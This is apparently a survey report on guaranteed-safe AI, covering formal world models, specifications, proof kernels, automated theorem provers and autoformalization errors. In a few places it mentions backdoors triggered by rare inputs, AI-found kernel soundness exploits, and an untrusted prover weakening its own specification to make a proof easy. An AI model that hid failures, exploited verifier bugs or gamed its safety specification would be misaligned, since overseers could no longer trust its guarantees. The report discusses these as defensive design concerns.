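# Progress toward guaranteed-safe AI: technical milestones since the 2024 position paper

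## What the 2024 framework requires and how progress is judged here

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee, meaning a proof that the system stays within stated limits or a proven bound on how likely it is to leave them. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 position paper by seventeen researchers, including David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author, recalls in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that several of them met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and noticed how much their separate research programmes were converging. The paper describes what those programmes have in common, and each author can still build the parts differently.

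Nora Ammann, another co-author, explains the aim in the same interview by comparing AI to bridges. She says, with some caution about the figure, that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. An engineer today can put the chance that a particular bridge will fail in the next ten years below one in a million, provided nobody loads it beyond its limit. That estimate requires a theory of how loads act on structures, which engineers cannot get just by driving lorries over the bridge. AI developers mostly rely on the equivalent of such test drives, training a system first and then testing what it does.

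Tests cover only a sample of the situations a system may face, and Ammann gives two reasons to worry about what they miss. A system may hide its failures from testers, for instance through a backdoor that only a rare input triggers. A powerful system may also change its surroundings so much that it ends up in situations nobody thought to test. These are good reasons to want something stronger than testing, but they don't show that anything stronger is achievable for the AI systems people now use.

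### Definition 3.1, worked through on a room heater

Under the paper's Definition 3.1, an AI system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that shows, with a proof or a bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and it allows the same options for specifications.

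Take an invented controller that switches a room heater on and off and must keep the room below 25 °C. A world model for it could be one equation:

$$T_{k+1} = 0.9\,T_k + 0.1\,T^{\mathrm{out}}_k + 2u_k + w_k$$

Here $T_k$ is the room temperature after $k$ steps of ten minutes, $T^{\mathrm{out}}_k$ is the outdoor temperature, and $u_k$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. In each step the room temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the outdoor temperature, and the heater adds two degrees if it is on. The term $w_k$ stands for everything else that affects the temperature, such as sunlight, draughts or a room full of people. The model also assumes that the outdoor temperature never exceeds 15 °C and that $w_k$ never exceeds 0.5.

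The safety specification is that $T_k < 25$ at every step $k$. The controller switches the heater on when the room is below 21 °C and off otherwise.

The verifier can then use a short induction to prove that a room that starts below 25 °C stays below it forever. Suppose the room is below 25 °C now. If it is also below 21 °C, the heater is on, and the next temperature is less than $0.9 \times 21 + 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 22.9$. If it is at 21 °C or above, the heater is off, and the next temperature is less than $0.9 \times 25 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 24.5$. Either way, the room is still below 25 °C. The proof covers every sequence of weather and draughts that the model allows, which no series of tests could do because there are infinitely many.

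The proof doesn't cover hot weather. On a day when it is 30 °C outside, the heater-off calculation gives 26 instead of 24.5 and the induction fails, as it should, because the room would drift towards 30 °C even without heating. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about the outside temperature doesn't hold that day. A partial remedy is to compare the room with the model while the controller runs and switch to a safe mode when they diverge. But the safe mode here is to turn the heater off, which doesn't cool the room. A safety specification also only rules out certain outcomes and doesn't set a goal, so a controller that never turned the heater on would satisfy this one even if the pipes froze.

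The assumption that $w_k$ never exceeds 0.5 is also rather strong. If $w_k$ instead follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, we can't be certain that the room stays below 25 °C, but we can bound the probability that it doesn't. With the heater off, the room can reach 25 °C in one step only if $w_k$ exceeds 1, which is five standard deviations and has a probability of about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. With the heater on, $w_k$ would have to exceed 2.6. Adding up the chances over the 52,560 ten-minute steps in a year gives a probability of at most about 1.5% that the room ever reaches the limit in that year, which is the kind of number that "quantitative guarantee" refers to.

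The choice between a set of models and a probability distribution over them can change the guarantee. Suppose the engineers know only that the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 0.25. If they use the whole set of models, the bound has to hold for the worst of them. At 0.25, a disturbance of 1 is only four standard deviations away, and the same calculation gives a probability bound of about 1.7, which is worthless because it exceeds 1. If they are instead willing to put 99% of their credence on 0.2 and 1% on 0.25, and count the second case as certain failure, the bound is about 2.5%. The controller and the room are the same under both approaches, so the bounds differ only because of what the engineers assume about draughts.

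The world model in this definition is the one the verifiers use, and it is separate from any model of the world the AI system may have inside it. If a neural network ran the heater, the verifiers would need the equation above, or a better one, and a way to bound what the network does within that model. They would not need to find out how the network represents temperature. Because verification depends on the verifiers' model, the objection that the world is too complex to model challenges a central part of the proposal.

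### The W, S and V scales

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each component on its own scale, ordered by how much safety a component at each level would provide if it could be built.

The framework ranks world models from W0 to W5. W0 has no explicit model, only the assumptions implicit in the training data. W1 is an opaque trained simulator, and W2 is a learned generator of causal models that people can test against known science. W3 models are probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, and W4 models have a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law. At W5, the guarantee assumes nothing about the world, so it must hold in every possible world.

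Specifications run from S0, no specification, to S7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. The levels between include preferences that a model has learned from human feedback and, higher up, formal statements that people can read and check. Verifiers run from V0, no quantitative guarantee, to V10. The lower levels cover testing of varying thoroughness, and the upper levels cover mathematical bounds and proofs. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at V8 or above, and that even very thorough adversarial testing therefore falls short.

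The heater's scores are uneven. Its world model, one equation that any engineer can inspect, would rate about W3. Its proof is near the top of the V scale. Its specification covers one kind of harm in one room, which is far from S7. A high grade on one scale can't make up for a low grade on another, because even a flawless proof based on a W1 simulator only establishes what happens in the simulator.

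Few of the people involved seem to think that S7 or W5 is a practical target. In The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber gives the example of an AI system that plans power infrastructure, with a proven estimate that a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its tolerances. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, finds it clear how the approach applies to self-driving cars and household robots, but much less clear how it applies to general language models. He reports that Goldhaber and Ammann see it as one part of a wider portfolio. Quinn Dougherty, who started a monthly newsletter on the field in July 2024, had spent some years telling people that formal verification was the wrong tool for AI safety. He was thinking of the ambition to write alignment down as a specification and prove that an implementation meets it. This proposal struck him as different because it treats assurance as a matter of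 degree, and it won him over. He also observes that researchers in this area tend to verify what AI models produce, such as programs and plans, more than the models themselves.

### Proof assistants, kernels and solvers

A reader can check the heater proof by eye, but proofs about real software run to thousands of lines, too many to trust a person or a language model to get every one right. A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known.

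The kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant that does little besides apply the rules of the underlying logic, checks the proof. The proof assistant also includes a great deal of software that helps people find proofs. This software doesn't need to be correct, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains in its account of a Lean proof about a cryptographic system. This makes proof assistants attractive for use with AI, since a proof can come from an untrusted source as long as the kernel is sound.

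The kernel also rejects proofs with gaps. On paper, a statistician can invoke the dominated convergence theorem, which gives conditions for exchanging a limit and an integral, in half a sentence. In Lean, the user must supply a dominating function and prove that it is integrable, that it dominates the sequence, that each function in the sequence is measurable, and that the sequence converges. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) uses this example to show that the kernel certifies a conditional statement. It does not check whether the assumptions are true. For the heater, the statement would be that if the room obeys the equation, the outdoor temperature stays at or below 15 °C, $w_k$ stays at or below 0.5, and the room starts below 25 °C, then the room stays below 25 °C.

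Automatic solvers handle the steps that need no insight. The most common type is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. To prove the heater-off case, an engineer would ask the solver for a room temperature of at least 21 and below 25, an outdoor temperature of at most 15 and a disturbance of at most 0.5 that together give a next temperature of 25 or more. The solver would return "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, which proves that half of the induction.

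Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus rely on solvers of this type. The programmer annotates the code with what must hold before and after each function runs. The verifier translates the code and annotations into logical formulas, which the solver tries to prove or disprove. This usually takes much less labour than using a proof assistant, but it requires trusting more software. The solver and the translator are both large programs, and a bug in either could let a false claim through. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that reduces how much must be trusted. It connects Lean to cvc5, a solver that outputs a proof along with its answer, and rebuilds that proof inside Lean so that the kernel can check it.

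The remaining concern is the kernel, where a soundness bug would let a false statement through. One such bug is enough to make any statement provable, because anything follows from a proof of the proposition False. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the record of a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, recommends independent checkers to guard against such bugs. AI systems have since begun to find them. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel soundness bug found with the help of an OpenAI model, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had turned one of the three into two separate exploits that derive False.

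The symbols in that title come from logic. A safety claim has the form "at every step, the system stays within its limits". This is a $\Pi_1$ statement, which one bad step can refute but no finite number of good steps can establish. "There is a proof" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and producing the proof establishes it. Verification thus replaces an endless check with a finite one. But this is legitimate only if the formal theory is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly, and both of those are also claims that something never goes wrong. Some dependence on an unproved statement therefore always remains, but engineers can make that statement small and examine it in several ways.

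*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) proves parts of Lean's kernel correct within Lean itself, and the work has already turned up one soundness bug, now repaired. Lean's reference manual describes a stricter procedure for checking proofs in high-risk situations, including "unaligned AI". A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool named comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and replays it outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. Kernel bugs probably matter more for guaranteed safe AI than for mathematics, because a mathematician is unlikely to hit an exploitable one by accident, while an AI system under pressure to produce certificates is in effect searching for one.

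Fixing the kernel does not help if the statement being proved is wrong. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* warns that if a proof assistant's definition of integer multiplication does not describe integer multiplication, theorems that use it no longer mean what they appear to mean. Likewise, if an engineer types 250 instead of 25.0 in a heater's specification, the kernel will certify a heater that can dangerously overheat the room.

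### Eight capabilities the framework needs

The body of the 2024 paper sets no dates or thresholds for success. Dougherty complained within weeks that the field's position papers were fine but lacked a roadmap, ideally one detailed enough to estimate how many people each approach needs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites the paper and lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research priorities, but it also gives directions without thresholds. The list below is therefore a reading of the 2024 paper, based on what its three components would need in practice, and its authors might well have divided the work differently.

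1. Finding proofs. A verifier at the top of the V scale has to produce proofs, and for systems of any size people can't write enough of them by hand. The authors expect progress in automated theorem proving to make such proofs much easier to get.

2. Faithful translation into formal language. Specifications begin as sentences, and the kernel can't tell whether the formal version means what the sentence meant. The authors propose a training loop for formal reasoning that bears on this.

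3. Writing code together with a proof that it meets its specification. If an AI system can supply both, nobody has to trust the system in order to trust the code. The Singapore document has a related idea, to distil part of what a trained model has learned into verified code: a physicist could write down the steering algorithm for a rocket but could not write down how she recognises her mother.

4. Doing the same for real software. The heater's controller is a few lines long, but it runs on an operating system and reads its thermometer through a driver, and a bug in either can defeat the proof. The Singapore document asks for verified components that fit together from the hardware upwards.

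5. Building probabilistic world models that people can audit. One equation will do for a room. A power grid or a hospital ward needs a model that is much larger and still open to inspection, and *The Singapore Consensus* concedes that such models remain challenging to construct.

6. Bounding failure when a neural network is in the loop. Replace the heater's rule with a trained network and the two-case proof disappears, since there are no longer two cases. What can take its place is a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find and easy to check and whose validity implies the property wanted. In the heater proof the set of temperatures below 25 °C played that part, and it took no finding.

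7. Bounding harm when the right world model is unknown. This is the trouble with the draughts, on a larger scale. Researchers speak of Knightian uncertainty when no single probability is defensible and only a set of possible models is, and the difficulty is to get a bound over the whole set that still means something.

8. Joining the parts in a working domain. Somebody has to put a world model, a specification and a verifier around one AI system that does a useful job, and show that the combination costs less than it is worth.

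Progress on the framework's components will be uneven. Proofs, formal statements and programs have exact definitions, so a machine can check at once whether an attempt succeeded, and an AI developer can use the result in training. There is no such automatic check for whether a model of a hospital ward is right. Rapid progress in theorem proving is therefore weak evidence of progress on world models, and averaging the two into one score for the framework would be a mistake.

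### Three grades of evidence

Results in this field vary widely in strength, and announcements do not always make the difference clear. This report therefore sorts them into three grades, which are benchmark results, real-artefact results and operational use. Neither these grades nor the eight capabilities come from the 2024 paper.

Suppose a company trains a language model to write heating controllers with proofs. The model solves 240 of 300 exercises in a fixed test set, and the kernel accepts all 240 proofs. This benchmark result shows that the model has the skill under test conditions, where somebody else has already written the specifications, each exercise fits on a page, and versions of the solutions may have been in the training data.

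The company then applies the model to the firmware of a thermostat that has been on sale for six years. This firmware was not written with proof in mind. It has a timer that overflows after 49 days and a holiday mode missing from the manual, and someone has to decide what the specification is before the model can prove anything. Suppose that after some months the model proves that the firmware never leaves the heater on above the limit. This is a real-artefact result, meaning a result on a system that exists for other reasons. It is worth much more than another forty exercises, although the thermostats in people's homes still run the old, unproved version.

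Operational use begins when the manufacturer ships the verified firmware and a landlord removes the separate cut-off switch because of it. Then somebody bears a loss if the guarantee fails, real winters test the world model, and the proof has to hold after every software update. A verified system in use can still rest on a poor specification, so this grade measures reliance and does not by itself measure safety. A very modest guarantee can also reach this grade, so a result's grade needs to be read alongside the capability it concerns. For example, a verified timer in a million thermostats is operational use of capability 4 but is no evidence of progress on capability 7.

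## AlphaProof and other systems that find machine-checked proofs

Two months after the position paper, George Tsoukalas announced PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam Competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. He and his colleagues had translated the problem statements into Lean and other formal languages, and an AI system had to supply the proofs. Tsoukalas (2024) reported on the Lean community's forum that the methods they tried had together solved one of the 640 Lean problems. In August 2026 a commercial prover finished the whole set. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced eight days after Tsoukalas's post, was an early sign of this change.

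### A proof as a game

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof treats a proof as a game in which Lean enforces the rules. Each move is a tactic, a command that people use to build Lean proofs. After each move, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available facts and the goals left to prove.

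In the heater theorem, for example, the facts in the game's opening state are the theorem's assumptions about the room, the weather and the disturbance, and the goal is to show that the next temperature is below 25 °C. One useful tactic splits the problem according to whether the room is below 21 °C, and Lean replaces the goal with two, one for the heater on and one for the heater off. A tactic for linear arithmetic proves each of them, and the game ends because no goals remain.

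Choosing the moves is hard because a tactic can take almost any expression as an argument. Splitting at 19 °C is as legal as splitting at 21 °C, but it leaves a case in which the heater may be on or off, so it only postpones the problem. AlphaProof narrows the choice with a language model that reads the proof state and proposes promising tactics.

A tree search then explores what follows from each proposal. DeepMind took this search from AlphaZero, its earlier program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each node of the tree is an unfinished proof, and each branch is a tactic. The search mostly explores promising branches, and tries less explored ones when those turn out worse than expected.

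The heater split requires the prover to prove both cases, a situation with no equivalent in chess. *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, describes a "product node" for this situation, which passes the score of the hardest case back up the tree. Averaging the scores would mislead the search. Suppose the outdoor limit were 30 °C instead of 15 °C. The heater-on case could still be proved, with a next temperature below 24.4 °C, but the heater-off case would be false. An average score would make the proof look half finished when it is impossible.

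AlphaProof also looks for disproofs. With the 30 °C limit, it could disprove the claim with the example of a room at 24.9 °C that warms to about 25.9 °C in one step. An engineer would find that counterexample at least as useful as a proof.

People have written far too few Lean proofs to train AlphaProof on those alone. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million informal problems into Lean, and AlphaProof spent weeks trying to prove or disprove the millions of resulting statements. DeepMind trained the language model further on each proof that Lean accepted, which let it solve harder problems. Mistranslations do limited harm in this process, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

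For the hardest contest problems, the team also ran the training loop during the contest itself. AlphaProof generated variations of the problem, proved what it could, and learned from those proofs until it found a full solution to the original. A variation of the heater theorem might lower the outdoor limit to 5 °C or drop the disturbance. Proving one theorem this way takes a lot of computing, but the method might suit a safety verifier, since a guarantee for one important system could easily justify several days of it.

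### What the 2024 Olympiad score covered

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem that year, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the solutions 28 out of 42 points. This is a silver-medal score, one point below the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

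DeepMind's systems had more time than the contestants, who work in two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems took minutes for one problem and up to three days for others. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started. For safety, the manual translation matters more than the extra time, which matters little, because AlphaProof's score is therefore evidence only of its ability to find proofs and not of any ability to state the right theorem.

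### Subgoals and lemmas

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time, while Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, started from an outline. They prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, to reason about a theorem in ordinary language and then write a Lean proof with the hard parts marked `sorry`, Lean's keyword for an unproved step. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, tried to prove each of these steps as a separate subgoal and could use the earlier subgoals as assumptions. Once every subgoal had a proof, they combined the proofs into a proof of the whole theorem.

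The team used this procedure mainly to make training data. They picked problems that the small model could not solve directly but whose subgoals it could all prove, and joined each completed proof to DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning. They trained a 671-billion-parameter model first on a few hundred of these examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model's proofs often did not follow its outline, so the researchers added a reward for proofs that kept the planned subgoals.

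On MiniF2F, whose test half contains 244 problems at the level of school competitions, the finished model proved 61.9% with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. Lean's checker automatically identifies any valid proof among the attempts, so a failed attempt only uses computing time. Repeated attempts would be a dubious way to score prose answers, because someone would have to pick the correct one out of thousands. Verification of an AI system could also use repeated attempts, since it needs only one valid proof.

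The model did much worse on harder and less familiar material. It solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems and 12 of the 100 in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. It proved 6 of 15 problems from a recent American school contest, while DeepSeek-V3, working in prose, got the right answer to 8. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap between formal and informal reasoning is closing. The comparison is inexact, however, because the prover was given the correct answer and had to prove it, while DeepSeek-V3 only had to find the answer.

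Three months later, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) centred its method on lemmas. Its model first writes small auxiliary theorems, then a main proof that uses them. Lean checks each lemma separately, so a failed attempt at the main theorem can still produce useful lemmas. The model also uses Lean's error messages to revise its proofs. With a modest number of revisions, it solved a 2022 Olympiad problem that had taken 8,192 fresh attempts without them.

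For the hardest problems, ByteDance used a "heavy" setting that runs for days. The model proposes about 5,000 conjectures, such as that an unknown function in the problem is injective or periodic, before it is clear how they might help. It then tries to prove or disprove each one. This produces several thousand facts, and a filter keeps a few hundred of them for the final attempt. ByteDance found that the lemmas with low proof success rates were often crucial.

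### Gold medals in Lean and in prose

ByteDance used these methods and a separate geometry engine to prove five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Harmonic, a formal reasoning company, also reached the gold-medal standard with Lean proofs, using the system described in *Aristotle* (2025). Aristotle is closer to AlphaProof than to Seed-Prover because it builds a proof step by step through a tree search. A model that reasons in ordinary language guides the search. Harmonic notes that step-by-step and whole-proof systems had repeatedly overtaken each other on benchmarks during the previous two years, so neither design is clearly better.

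The more famous gold-level results of that summer were proofs written in ordinary prose and graded by people, not checked by machine. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI's experimental model scored 35 points under contest time limits, with no internet or tools, and three former Olympiad medallists graded it. Google DeepMind's entry, announced in Luong and Lockhart's (2025) *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, also consisted of prose solutions for human judges.

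The prose results may be better evidence of general reasoning, since OpenAI used a model it had not built for the Olympiad. The Lean results matter more for the 2024 framework. Three experts can grade six solutions, but they can't read every proof an automated verifier would produce, and a persuasive prose proof can contain a false step. The two lines of work also support each other, because both Aristotle and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 use informal reasoning to decide what to prove formally.

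### PutnamBench from one problem to all of them

Progress on PutnamBench sped up during 2025. By December the leading system was Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence. The company's earlier report, *Aleph prover*, states that the system solved 637 of 672 problems and that the previous best was 462 of 660. The updated report, *Aleph prover* (2026), states that it solved every problem.

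| Date | System | PutnamBench problems proved in Lean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best of several methods | 1 of 640 | Tsoukalas |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | Ren and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | Over 50% | *Seed-Prover* |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |

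The complete run cost $49,714, or about $74 per problem, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469. The average proof took six hours and was 924 lines long, and the longest was 7,598. Logical Intelligence ran the test itself, which is a less serious weakness here than it would be for most benchmarks because anyone with the proof files can check them with Lean.

A perfect score still leaves some doubt about what it measures. The company found errors in 28 of the formal statements, about 4% of the set, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all its corrections. The contest problems are also old, and their solutions appear in books and on websites, so a model may have read an informal proof before it wrote the formal one. Tsoukalas's team kept formal proofs out of the benchmark to limit leakage but could do nothing about the informal ones.

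The December 2025 Putnam contest was a cleaner test because its problems were new, so a system could not have memorised the solutions. The company Axiom Math reports in *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* that its system produced Lean proofs for 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and for the other 4 within days.

With PutnamBench finished, the Lean project's lean-eval leaderboard is a natural successor. Mathematicians have already proved most of its theorems, but its organisers expected formal proofs of them to be largely beyond the models publicly available at launch. They dropped candidate problems that Aristotle could solve with a single query. In late 2026 the leaderboard lists Axiom Math's prover first, with 264 problems solved. These include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a recent result by Wang and Zahl about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. This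 is still a benchmark result, although professional mathematicians care about the theorems.

### Research problems and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

At the end of 2025, the developers of these systems did not claim that the systems could do research. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the report on ByteDance's next version, says that the prover could not make contributions comparable to those of human experts, and attributes this to a "dependency issue". Research usually requires knowledge of particular papers, whereas contest problems are designed not to. A prover would therefore have to find the relevant papers, reason from them, and formalize both the papers and the new result.

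In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. The company submitted prose arguments and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Six months later, it attached Lean proofs to the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came from a then-unreleased version of its Astra model. Quartz (2026) reports that each of these problems had been open for at least ten years. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. The model generated the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped write them up and formalize them.

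Quartz reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry`, the placeholder Lean uses for an unproved step. A complete proof requires this, but a file without `sorry` can still assume a claim as an axiom or define a term in an unexpected way. Checking for these problems means listing the axioms behind each theorem, which takes one command, and having an expert read the definitions.

The October 2026 release was much larger and less uniform. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results followed a fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports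 that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. These figures don't yield a success rate, because OpenAI published the results it judged significant.

Some of the claims would be major discoveries if correct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras, and a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeta result and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow the standard procedure.

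Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version shortly after publication. OpenAI warns that the rest, which have only prose proofs, may contain errors. Within a day, the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in a proof, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches but a tired reader can miss.

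Independent checking had barely begun when these reports appeared. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. The group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published compute estimates but neither the prompts nor the model's name. Outsiders can check the derivations of the formalized results without OpenAI's cooperation by running the Lean files. They would still have to read the theorem statements and decide whether the results are new.

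*Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (2026), a number theory paper, is a smaller example of the technology's use in ordinary research. Two of its authors used Aristotle, which found the first proofs of the main comparison results and verified them in Lean. A third author studied those proofs, asked Aristotle to clarify them, and wrote new ones for publication. The Lean kernel had already confirmed that the theorems were true, but the authors evidently wanted proofs that people could understand.

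The formalized solutions to these open problems are closer to results on real artefacts than to benchmark scores, because nobody set the problems as a test for AI. But the artefacts are theorems, and no one has yet had to rely on them to keep a machine within its limits.

### From theorems to safety guarantees

Developers can trust a kernel-checked proof without trusting the system that produced it, so they could use these provers in safety cases without understanding them, as long as a person fixes the theorem statement in advance. Aleph proposed changes to 28 theorem statements, and people checked every one by hand. An untrusted system with the same freedom in a safety case could weaken its own specification until the proof became easy.

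Skill at proving theorems doesn't supply the world model, because the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions fit the world. A proof about Kakeya sets doesn't need that check, since in mathematics the definitions are the subject matter, but someone would have to measure a room to find out whether the heater equation fits it.

Better provers can still make world models more useful. Disproofs show when a specification fails even under the engineers' own assumptions, as in the 30 °C case. An automated prover could also plausibly find the soundness proof that a world model needs to reach level W4. If proofs took less work, engineers could choose richer models that they would otherwise avoid as too laborious to reason about. In each case, people or other tools have to supply the physics first.

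Programs are a more natural next step because they have exact meanings. Logical Intelligence says that it built Aleph to verify code, fine-tuned it on properties of code, and then found that it also did well on competition problems. That suggests the two skills overlap, but PutnamBench tests only mathematics, and program benchmarks provide separate evidence of how well a system verifies code.

These systems will probably perform somewhat worse on software than on mathematics. Most lean-eval problems need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. A theorem about a thermostat's firmware needs a formal account of the programming language, the hardware timer and every function that the code calls, and most of that account is specific to the product. ByteDance described a similar dependency issue in research mathematics, where the dependencies are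 published papers instead of undocumented code.

However, many proofs about programs are long but not deep. They consist of hundreds of cases like the two in the heater example, and current provers handle large numbers of small lemmas cheaply. Aleph's PutnamBench run produced 12,119 lemmas and theorems at an average of about $4 each. If lemmas about firmware cost a similar amount, cost would no longer be a good reason to leave most software unverified.

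Software also changes, and its proofs have to change with it. Although lean-eval accepts any correct proof, however unreadable, a 7,000-line proof that no person can follow would be very hard to repair by hand after an update. That may not matter if a prover can produce a new one overnight. A company could then discard old proofs and have its engineers focus on the specification, which has to stay readable because people have to agree to it.

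## Translating informal mathematics and requirements into formal statements

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean before AlphaProof was run on them. In autoformalization, a model translates statements from ordinary language into formal ones, and some systems formalize the accompanying proofs as well. The guaranteed-safe framework depends on this translation because safety requirements are usually first written in ordinary language.

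### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the heater's thermometer reports whole degrees, and the landlord asks that the margin between the reading and the 25 °C limit never be negative. A translator might give the readings Lean's type ℕ, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write this:

```lean
theorem margin_never_negative (T : ℕ → ℕ) (k : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ 25 - T k :=
  Nat.zero_le _
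```

Here `T k` is the reading at step $k$, and the second line looks like a direct translation of the landlord's sentence. The third line is a complete proof, which uses the fact that no natural number is less than zero. Lean accepts it, but the theorem holds for any readings, including those from a room that stays at 40 °C. Subtraction on ℕ must produce a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the true answer would be negative. For a reading of 40, `25 - T k` is 0 instead of −15, so the margin counts as non-negative even though the room is 15 degrees too hot.

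Changing the type of the readings to ℤ, the integers, fixes the statement. The second line then means that the reading never exceeds 25. The old proof no longer works, and the statement cannot be proved until someone adds assumptions about the heater, which is what an engineer would want.

Division causes a similar problem, because Lean returns 0 when a number is divided by zero and when a matrix has no inverse. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) describes a model that had to translate the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The formal statement is false because Lean treats the zero matrix as its own inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

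Developers know about these traps. The prompt for *Hilbert* (2025), a theorem-proving system, forbids subtraction and division on natural numbers unless the theorem statement requires them. A prover needs this exception, but it would allow the heater theorem, whose statement contains the subtraction.

A translation can be too weak or too strict. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats a requirement as the set of behaviours the user intends, and a formal statement is correct if it allows exactly that set. The heater theorem is too weak because it allows every behaviour. A statement requiring a constant 21 °C would be too strict, and engineers would probably notice because the prover would fail on every reasonable controller. Weak statements are more dangerous for a safety case because they are easier to prove and produce no warning.

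Errors in the assumptions can have the same effect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a contest problem whose formal version assumed that a pattern had no shorter period, although Lean could easily prove that it had one. The assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

### The loop from Szegedy

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues expected translation and proof to improve together. They took their plan from a 2020 proposal by their co-author Christian Szegedy.

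A system would first index the informal and formal literature of mathematics and computer science so that it could retrieve relevant passages. Language models would then extract statements and definitions and translate them into formal language. To train the first translator, developers would combine a few human-checked translations with cycle-consistency training, in which a model translates a statement into formal language and back again, then learns from any difference between the result and the original. A second model would learn from existing formal libraries how to write proofs.

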